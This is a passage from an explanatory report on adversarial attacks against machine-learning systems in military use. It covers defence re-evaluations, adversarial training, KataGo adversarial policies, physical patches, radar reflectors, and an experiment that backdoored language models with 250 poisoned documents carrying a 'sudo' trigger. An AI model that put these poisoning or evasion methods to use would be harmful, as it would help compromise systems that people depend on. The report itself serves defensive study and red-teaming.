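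A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly. All seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. An attack program uses the gradient to calculate which way to change each pixel, and these defences made the gradient useless, for instance by rounding the pixel values or randomly altering the picture before classifying it. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and the researchers found them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and by averaging the gradient over many random alterations.

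One team combined its rounding defence with another technique and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30 percent, lower than the other technique achieved alone. Another team resized and padded pictures at random, and dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". The averaging method made such an attack practical, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

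Inventors responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017 and about a third did in 2018, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from three leading conferences. The inventors of one defence had claimed 50 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the true figure was at most 0.16 percent. The inventors of a detector had claimed that it caught 71 percent of attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got every attack past it. Their altered pictures were less likely to raise an alarm than untouched ones.

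Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools. Many inventors had tested their defence by reusing an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues designed each of their attacks by hand and concluded that nobody can automate this work. That judgement is six years old, and AI coding tools may have made it outdated. To the extent that it still holds, a military needs skilled people to find weaknesses in its own models.

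| Re-evaluation | Defences tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detection methods | Evaded all 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | Broke 6 completely and 1 partly; 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Circumvented all 13 to varying degrees |

Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least partly. This is not an estimate of the general failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate a variety of ideas. Tramèr and colleagues also aimed to show that the original claims were wrong, which did not always require reducing accuracy to zero. But all thirteen defences they tested had passed peer review, and most had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests. A military should probably put little weight on a supplier's assurance that its model resisted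 attack, unless someone with no stake in the result has tried to break the model.

### Adversarial training and its price

Both of the defences that held in 2018 train the model on attacked pictures. The best-known version of this method, adversarial training, looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner part is an attack, which finds the worst permitted change δ for each picture. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures, which keep their correct labels. Developers alternate the two, so that each new batch of attacks is aimed at the latest version of the model. This makes the developers the leaders in a Stackelberg game.

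Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that the inventors of adversarial training had claimed for it. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the model still labelled 47 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and at half that limit more than 70 percent. Adversarial training remains the most effective defence for vision models, according to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025). Even so, the model mislabelled more than half of the pictures at the larger limit.

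The method includes an attack in every training step, so if the attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a paper on attacking models that handle both images and text, describes the same limits and adds that the method scales poorly to large models and has a persistent trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

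The size of this trade-off varies. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a model that corrects errors in quantum computers, a task far from military imagery. Adversarial training lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 percent and cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent. But when the researchers retrained the attacker, it found a new weak point that had not been found in the earlier version of the model.

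Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks come. If all errors were equally serious and the decoder's figures held for a military model, the training would improve overall results once attacks made up more than about 2 percent of inputs, since 1.5/(1.5 + 75) ≈ 0.02. A model that lost 10 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 47 under attack would break even at about 18 percent. Most of a surveillance drone's inputs are not attacks, so an army could reasonably prefer the undefended model in peacetime and the defended one against an enemy known to be studying the model.

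### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of testing a defence against a list of attacks. The proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no change to a given picture smaller than a radius *r* will alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

A common way to get one is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer would get at least a share *p* of the votes, with *p* above one half, the guaranteed radius is

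*r* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. The system has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 90 percent, for example, *r* is 0.32. This radius limits the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and moving each of them by 8/255 produces a total change of 1.74. A person would not notice that change, but the certificate covers less than a fifth of it. More noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to classify, which lowers ordinary accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes small radii and heavy computation as general weaknesses of the approach.

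A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier can have a valid certificate for labelling a truck as a tent. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned training data or changes outside the radius, such as zebra stripes or a tarpaulin. Attackers can exploit these gaps. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that are larger than the certificate allows but still look natural, and can cause the classifier to give a wrong answer along with a certificate for it.

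### Attack and repair in Go

The experiments on images mostly cover one or two rounds of the contest. Researchers have followed it for longer in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. They attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. KataGo can search ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

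In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversarial policy, to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversarial policy could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters. Using 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, it learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game with the adversarial policy ahead under the computer scoring rules. It lost to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo did not come from playing Go well.

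The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this one found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped only somewhat. At ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

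From December 2022, 0.08 percent of the games in KataGo's training run started from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo. They also built two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of automated attack and repair. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo uses.

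| Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early-pass trick | 99.9% | None |
| Rule against early passing | Same attacker | 0 of 1,000 games | – |
| Same rule | New attacker, captures rings | 95.7% | 4,096 visits |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Same attacker | 0 of 50 games | 32 visits |
| Same network | Retrained attacker | 47% | 4,096 visits |
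| More such training, to December 2023 | Retrained attacker | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| Further positions added, to May 2024 | Retrained attacker, larger rings | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Final attacker | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Retrained attacker | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The percentages are not all comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more. Still, every repair stopped the attack it was built for, and every newly trained attacker found a way to beat the repaired KataGo. Most of these attackers found another version of the ring. The differences between these versions are trivial to people, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately.

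The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had not taken part in them. It won 81 percent of games when the defended program used 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, a level at which the original ring attack had won 97 percent against the unrepaired KataGo. Finding attacks over the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, whereas Lohn had argued that attacking takes fewer resources than defending. But the defender in Go always needed another repair, because repairs that took little computing didn't generalise.

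Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case for the defender. The rules limit the attacker's moves, the program is much better than its human opponents, and making it more robust need not weaken its ordinary play. None of this is true of a truck detector. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. Years of reliable use are therefore weak evidence that a learned system can withstand an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

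### Poisoning with 250 documents

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks. The best-known recent experiment on poisoning comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and their academic partners. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether larger language models are harder to poison because they train on more clean text.

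The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. ExecutiveGov reports that the trigger was the word "sudo", a common computer command. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

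The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the attack had required the same share as for the smallest model, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text, so defenders have less reason to expect a large volume of data to dilute the poison.

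Gibberish is a narrow kind of misbehaviour, and a user would notice it immediately. Anthropic describes the experiment as using simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". An enemy would be more interested in an assistant that quietly leaves one unit out of an intelligence summary, and the experiment did not test anything like that. Souly and colleagues tried two other behaviours, again finding that the number of poisoned examples was what mattered. They got an existing model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned another to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

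They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them where a developer collects text, get them past any filters, and hope that the backdoor survives later training. Someone would then have to include the trigger in the model's input. ExecutiveGov connected the result to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, and wrote that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size". The experiment supports that claim only for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions.

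Poisoning can still delay adaptation. A poisoned model behaves normally in ordinary tests, so its owner may have no reason to look for a repair until the attacker uses the trigger.

Defences for finished language models have fared much like those for image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues report that defences tuned to known attacks often weaken when attackers adapt.

### From the laboratory to military systems

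These experiments give the attacker far more access than an army could normally expect. Athalye and colleagues think that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the target model's design and training method and send it queries. That is sensible for a commercial web service, but an enemy can rarely get that much access to a drone's model. The Go attackers likewise trained against a fixed copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked.

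In the image experiments, the attacker edits a digital file after the picture is taken, which avoids the problems of angle, distance and light. Experiments with printed patches, and RAND's tests of how much an attacker needs to know, deal directly with the difficulties an attacker would face in the field. The models in the image experiments are also public, and many of the results come from tiny pictures with ten possible labels. Military detectors work on larger scenes and are trained partly on data that outsiders can't get.

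Laboratory success rates for attacks seem too high for the battlefield, but the standard limit on changes to an image makes tests understate the threat. Researchers require the altered picture to look unchanged because the task would otherwise be too easy, and an army has no such requirement. A truck crew can use a net, a tarpaulin or bright stripes, as long as the software gets the wrong answer and no person looks closely. A model that scores well at ε = 8/255, where each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, has therefore not been tested against the attacks it will most probably face.

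Laboratory defenders also get help that a military wouldn't. Wang and colleagues sent KataGo's developer records of the games in which their attacker had beaten it, so the developer knew what to repair. A military can't count on its enemy to report a successful attack. The Go results therefore probably understate how long a military would take to detect an attack in a war, even if they overstate how easily an enemy could build one.

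### Does secrecy help?

Computer-security specialists generally distrust defences that depend on secrecy, because attackers may be able to discover how they work. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning, so a military that keeps its models secret would still need defences that work even if the attacker knows their mechanism.

Transfer attacks are one reason for the distrust. Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who knew what type of detector they faced but had neither its parameters nor its exact training data. Attacks built on a substitute model also got past the detectors that the white-box attacks had beaten. Attackers can find a good substitute much more easily when an army builds on a public model or buys from a company that also sells to others.

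However, attacks developed against one model often fail against another. Tramèr and colleagues say that transfer requires a substitute model very similar to the target, and that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time. In Go, the ring-capturing program won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that it had never trained against. Updates to the target can also make an attack less effective. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained on an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones.

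But the idea behind an attack can transfer to other programs more easily than the attack itself. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the program's games, learned to capture rings without computer assistance, and won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. Other players later used the same idea against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Keeping a program's code secret should therefore protect it better against a precisely calculated pattern than against a crude trick such as zebra stripes.

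## Experiments on military sensors

A pattern meant to fool the model behind a drone's camera must still work after it is printed and viewed from a distance through glare and dust. Zhang and colleagues devote most of the RAND report that sets out their adaptation loop to examining how well laboratory attacks work under such conditions. They did the work for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and finished it in August 2021, so the results apply to the models of that time.

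Zhang and colleagues imagined the US military searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept voice communications. Humans can examine only a small part of what these sensors collect, so AI searches the material and passes possible finds to a person for confirmation. The enemy wants to hide the asset and can change only the physical scene or its own transmissions. The researchers excluded tampering with images inside the military's network because an intruder with that access could do more destructive things.

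They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. In their view, such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target, are hard to deliver, and often achieve less than cheaper methods. The strength of the evidence for this varies a lot by sensor.

### How much an attacker needs to know

The first experiment was purely digital. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures often used in laboratory contests, and it labelled 73 percent of the test pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the single-step method. An attacker without access to the model had to build the attack on a substitute model.

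| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's structure | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The model's structure only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Even the worst-informed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to little better than the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten labels. An attacker with full knowledge lowered it by only another 10 percentage points.

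The experiment probably understates the value of secrecy in a war. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images in CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor raised the target's accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 percent, but two armies' images would differ in much more than sharpness.

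The team also tried two defences, and both had serious drawbacks. The first was to split the training data into parts, train a model on each, and switch to a spare if the enemy stole the model in use. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, each model was only 10 to 12 percent accurate under a black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence was to scramble the pixels in a way the enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but cut the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

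### Printed patches seen from the air

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, usually colourful, that disrupts a detector when it appears in the scene. A patch can be obvious to a human, unlike the alterations made to pictures in most laboratory contests.

To test patches outdoors, the RAND team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone operator filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They ran the film through three detectors, one trained on satellite pictures, one on aerial pictures of cars, and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The patches' designers knew everything about each detector. When they inserted the patches digitally into existing images, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three.

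The patches had much less effect on the real Jeep. In images taken from about 100 feet up, they caused detectors to identify the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the team's technical paper on the experiment, calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", whereas the RAND report describes some success at low altitude. The paper acknowledges that some of the evaluations were qualitative and that the team did not vary the conditions systematically. None of the detectors was state of the art or tuned to the site. The one trained on satellite pictures often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch, so it was a poor test of whether a patch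 can hide a vehicle.

The limit of 100 feet applies to one camera and one size of patch. It depends on how much ground each pixel covers, so a camera with four times the magnification would show the pattern just as clearly from 400 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against an aircraft at 25,000 feet, but they seem to scale up the distance without allowing for the aircraft's longer lens. They also found that the detectors could recognise the Jeep at a scale where the patch no longer affected them, and this result is more likely to hold up.

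A drone that attacks its target gets much closer to it than a surveillance aircraft does. In its last seconds of flight, it may come within the range at which a patch works, but by then it may already have locked on to the vehicle.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues have another argument against trying to hide a moving vehicle. Even if a patch worked 99 percent of the time, they calculate, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for clever software to follow it. They assume video at 30 frames per second. If the detector finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, the average interval between detections is

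1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

A note in their report adds the assumption that errors are uncorrelated, so the result in one frame does not affect the next. On that assumption, the vehicle would have only a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of going unseen for ten seconds, and almost no chance of going unseen for a minute.

Successive video frames are far from independent. They are a thirtieth of a second apart and show the same vehicle at nearly the same angle, size and brightness, so a detector that fails on one will usually fail on the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the outcome stays the same for *B* seconds at a time and is then redrawn at random. The average interval between successful periods is *B*/0.01, or 100*B*, seconds.

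| How long each outcome lasts | Average interval between detections |
|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds |
| 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10 seconds | About 17 minutes |

The detector still finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but those frames come in a few bursts. In 17 minutes, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 17 kilometres. In the extreme case, "99 percent success" could mean that a patch always hides 99 vehicles out of 100 from the detector and never hides the last one.

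Following the truck could be hard even if the frames were independent, because it would move 55 metres between detections, and software that accepts a detection from a single frame will also accept many false alarms. However, RAND's argument is stronger against a realistic patch than against the hypothetical one. If a patch worked 70 percent of the time and each outcome lasted ten seconds, the detector would find the vehicle every 33 seconds on average.

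### Other tests of patches

The main contrary evidence dates from the month RAND finished its research. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights exceed RAND's limit of 100 feet (about 30 metres). The patches reduced the detector's average confidence by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the patch's placement.

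These attackers were much better prepared than RAND. They built their patches from hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights, whereas RAND built its patches from public datasets that only roughly resembled the desert site. An army might be able to prepare this well when hiding a fixed depot from a satellite on a predictable path, but a truck driver on an unfamiliar road could not.

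The detector may also still find the car when its confidence drops, and some of the drop comes from covering the roof with any pattern. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, random patterns lowered confidence by 29 percent on the street and 51 percent in the car park, while the optimised patches lowered it by 71 and 88 percent. They didn't film random patterns outdoors, so their physical results don't show how much the optimisation contributed.

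The outdoor figures in Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, are identical to those of Du and colleagues and appear in a table that cites the earlier paper, so they are not from a second field test. The digital results are new, and random patterns again had a large effect. The detector's mean average precision, a score that rewards both finding objects and labelling them correctly, fell from 56 to 20 percent with random patterns on the roof and to 6 percent with optimised ones.

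The attack that works best in digital tests may not work best outdoors. Patterned strips on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence more than a patch on its roof in the digital tests, but the roof patch did better in both direct comparisons outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint make the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. A military that tested its detectors only digitally could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

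*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports the newest test, which took place mostly in simulation. The test used a roof decal designed with only the colours that the team's printer could reproduce. Against a model that outlines vehicles in an image, the decal succeeded in 69 percent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres, and 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. This decline fits RAND's result, although the similar heights may be a coincidence because the cameras differed.

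The decal's success rate also varied by model, from 1 percent against some to 88 percent against another at the same viewing angle. Keeping secret which model a drone carries could therefore protect it better against physical patches than RAND's experiment with tiny pictures suggests.

Shrestha and colleagues then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as

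1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95 percent confidence, which is 13.3 percent for *n* = 21. But the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. If photographs of the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, *n* is closer to 7 and the limit rises to 35 percent. The problem is the same as with RAND's video frames.

The failure also deserves little weight because the team ran these photographs through a detector, and even in simulation the decal had done at most 2.6 percentage points better against detectors than an unoptimised decal of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

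The newer work strengthens RAND's finding that patches quickly lose effectiveness with distance. Du and colleagues got a substantial effect from 60 metres, so the claim that patches don't work from the air at all looks too strong. All of these tests used ordinary cameras, so they don't cover the thermal cameras that drones use at night.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and in any weather, but its images are hard for an untrained person to interpret, so militaries have a strong incentive to automate the task.

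An enemy can use corner reflectors against radar, where printed patterns don't work. These cheap metal shapes show up as bright spots in radar images. Zhang and colleagues calculated how such reflectors would look and added them to existing radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images that included reflectors, its score recovered to 56 percent.

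The researchers concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, since the defender can update the model and a bright spot attracts attention. But they tested the retrained detector only on the same kind of reflector in the same position, not on the kind of variation that defeated most repairs to Go-playing programs. They also expected that a large enough reflector could obscure a scene entirely, which retraining would not solve.

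Attackers might fool radar classifiers more often by optimising where they place reflectors. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation program to choose the positions and orientations of four simulated reflectors on and around a vehicle, without assuming that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. A classifier misidentified the vehicle in 69.1 percent of views, compared with only 7.4 percent for random positions that covered the same directions. The attack therefore depended on weaknesses in the model and not just on the reflectors' brightness. With eight optimised reflectors, the misidentification rate rose to 82.2 percent.

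This weakens RAND's case on radar, but less than it would appear from the numbers. The attackers had full knowledge of the model, and their simulation left out radar shadows. In practice, attackers would also need to place the reflectors precisely and realign them if the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings. The attack makes the software misidentify a vehicle rather than miss it, so an analyst may still look at a howitzer labelled as a different vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar system.

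An enemy with suitable transmitters could instead send false echoes to the radar. Zhang and colleagues point out that this could fool human analysts as well as software, so the enemy would gain nothing by designing signals that fool only the AI.

### Intercepted speech

For the third sensor, Zhang and colleagues attacked a public model that identifies speakers by voice. It named the right speaker 82 percent of the time on average on Mandarin recordings of 100 people. They compared a sophisticated attack, which adds calculated static that people cannot hear, with three simple changes to the recording.

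| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Slightly reducing the audio sampling rate, which listeners don't notice, did far more damage than the sophisticated adversarial attack. This result is RAND's clearest evidence that an enemy would have little reason to use adversarial machine learning.

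The comparison is unfair to the sophisticated attack, however, because its inventors designed it to fool models that transcribe speech, not models that identify speakers. The RAND team found that the attack could succeed every time against a transcription model. In one example, a model transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although a listener would have heard the original words. But the attack required full knowledge of the model, and background noise was enough to ruin it when the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio.

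Zhang and colleagues were least reassuring about attacks on speech systems, which they thought could be approaching practical use. They cited a newer attack that needed only the target system's outputs in response to queries. It worked over the air 70 to 100 percent of the time, though usually in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

The defender could also adapt more easily to the simple changes. Zhang and colleagues proposed training models on recordings with many different sampling rates, but didn't test this. They found that the simple changes left clear statistical traces, while the sophisticated attack was much harder to distinguish from normal speech. An enemy might therefore start with the simple methods and move on to sophisticated ones once the defender had adapted.

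### Combining sensors

A pattern printed to fool a camera doesn't fool a radar or a voice-recognition model, so Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, which combines detections from several sensors into one judgement. A military can do something similar with a single camera by running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, since a printed pattern is unlikely to work at every scale.

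The simplest way to combine sensors is a majority vote. Suppose each of three sensors detects a real target 90 percent of the time, gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and makes errors independently of the others. The invented figures below compare a majority vote with a rule that accepts a detection from any one sensor. A sensor is "defeated" if the enemy has stopped it from reporting the target at all.

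| | Any one sensor | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Finds target, all sensors working | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Finds target, one sensor defeated | 99% | 81% |
| Finds target, two sensors defeated | 90% | 0% |
| False alarms, all sensors working | 14.3% | 0.7% |

No voting rule is best against both hiding and decoys. A majority vote among three sensors nearly eliminates false alarms, but an enemy who defeats two of them can hide from the whole system even if the third detects the target perfectly. Accepting any single detection prevents this, but a decoy then has to fool only one sensor.

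Sensors can also fail together without enemy interference. Zhang and colleagues studied an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary.

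According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensors failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. But they infer that the car trusted each detection as it appeared instead of combining data from its sensors. The crash is therefore better evidence for keeping a record of each object than against voting.

Their main recommendation was that a fused system should keep a list of the objects around it and try to match each new detection to one of them, whatever its current label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

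An enemy might be able to fool a system like the original Uber software by making a truck's label change often, without hiding the truck. The RAND team didn't build or attack a fused system, so their case for fusion is based only on reasoning and this one accident.

### What the risk estimate leaves out

Zhang and colleagues warned that they had tested only a few combinations of model and attack, mostly with public models and data, and that success rates would differ for others. They advised the Pentagon to repeat the experiments on the models it actually uses. But they also had reason to doubt the literature, because they could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

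Elie Alhajjar of the US Military Academy takes the opposite view in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (2022), an essay for NATO's air power centre. He calls adversarial attacks a "tangible threat" and argues that militaries will use AI most in areas the enemy controls or contests, where the enemy has the time and means to prepare such attacks. He reports no experiments of his own, and his examples come mainly from laboratories and civilian life. But his point about preparation is good, and it may help explain why Du and colleagues succeeded at heights where the RAND team failed.

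RAND's conclusion also covers only one family of methods. If a crude change to a recording cuts correct speaker identification from 82 to 32 percent, an enemy doesn't need a sophisticated attack, but the defender's system is still unreliable. RAND's results don't rule out other crude methods either, such as the zebra stripes on Russian trucks.

The RAND study also excluded attacks through computer networks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that academic attacks may fail in real conditions and that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical, if the attacker can get access. This suggests that some of the risk lies in the attacks that RAND excluded. The paper appears to cite the RAND report for its claim about academic attacks, so it is not independent support for RAND's finding.

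Decoys are the most important omission from the sensor experiments. Armies already use them in combat, but Zhang and colleagues left them for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Their calculation about video frames favours decoys. A patch has to work in almost every frame to hide a vehicle, while a decoy that fools the detector in only 1 percent of frames would cause a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average, if errors are independent, as RAND assumes. If the errors were correlated, the alarms would be less frequent but last longer, which might make them more convincing.

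Zhang and colleagues note that the defender gains a training example from every decoy an analyst recognises. Even so, a test of decoys would have to measure more than the model's accuracy, because decoys mainly burden the analysts who check its finds. Suppose that analysts can check 60 finds an hour and the detector correctly reports 20 real targets. If decoys add 100 false finds that look just as plausible, the analysts can check only half of the total in an hour, and on average they will miss 10 of the real targets. The test would also need an ordinary decoy for comparison, since Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack is of most interest if it outperforms existing low-cost methods.

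## Government programmes that attack their own systems

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, once challenged a squad of Marines to get past a detector it was developing. The detector was part of a programme called Squad X and was meant to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Paul Scharre describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose retold the story in January 2023 in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

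### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch the robot before the system detected them. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that it detected none of the eight. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

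Unlike attackers in most laboratory contests, the Marines could try anything they liked. They invented several new tricks in a day, apparently without needing to know the model's internals, which is the best argument for letting people attack a system freely.

The trial is weak evidence about detectors. Task & Purpose gives no detection rate for Marines who simply walked up on the seventh day, so the system may have been poor at spotting anyone. The sample is also small. If the eight approaches were independent, the true detection rate could be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 39 percent if each pair is counted as one approach. The account comes from one official, and Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

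The Marines' task was also easy in some ways. Nobody was shooting at them, and a human sentry would have heard the two in the box. The engineers could have added boxes and fir trees to the training data and tested the system against the Marines again, but the article doesn't describe a second test.

### What an operational test has to include

NIST defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, in order to improve security by showing the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes this definition and explains that laboratory results may not carry over to military operations, because researchers have mostly had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

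A red team has to be able to attack the whole system, because an enemy can. Bastian's (2025) slides for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, mark eight points where someone could attack a battlefield system.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| The scene, while the owner collects training data | Arranges it to poison the data |
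| Sensors | Manipulates them directly |
| Link from the sensors to the stored data | Corrupts the feed |
| Database | Breaks in and poisons the data |
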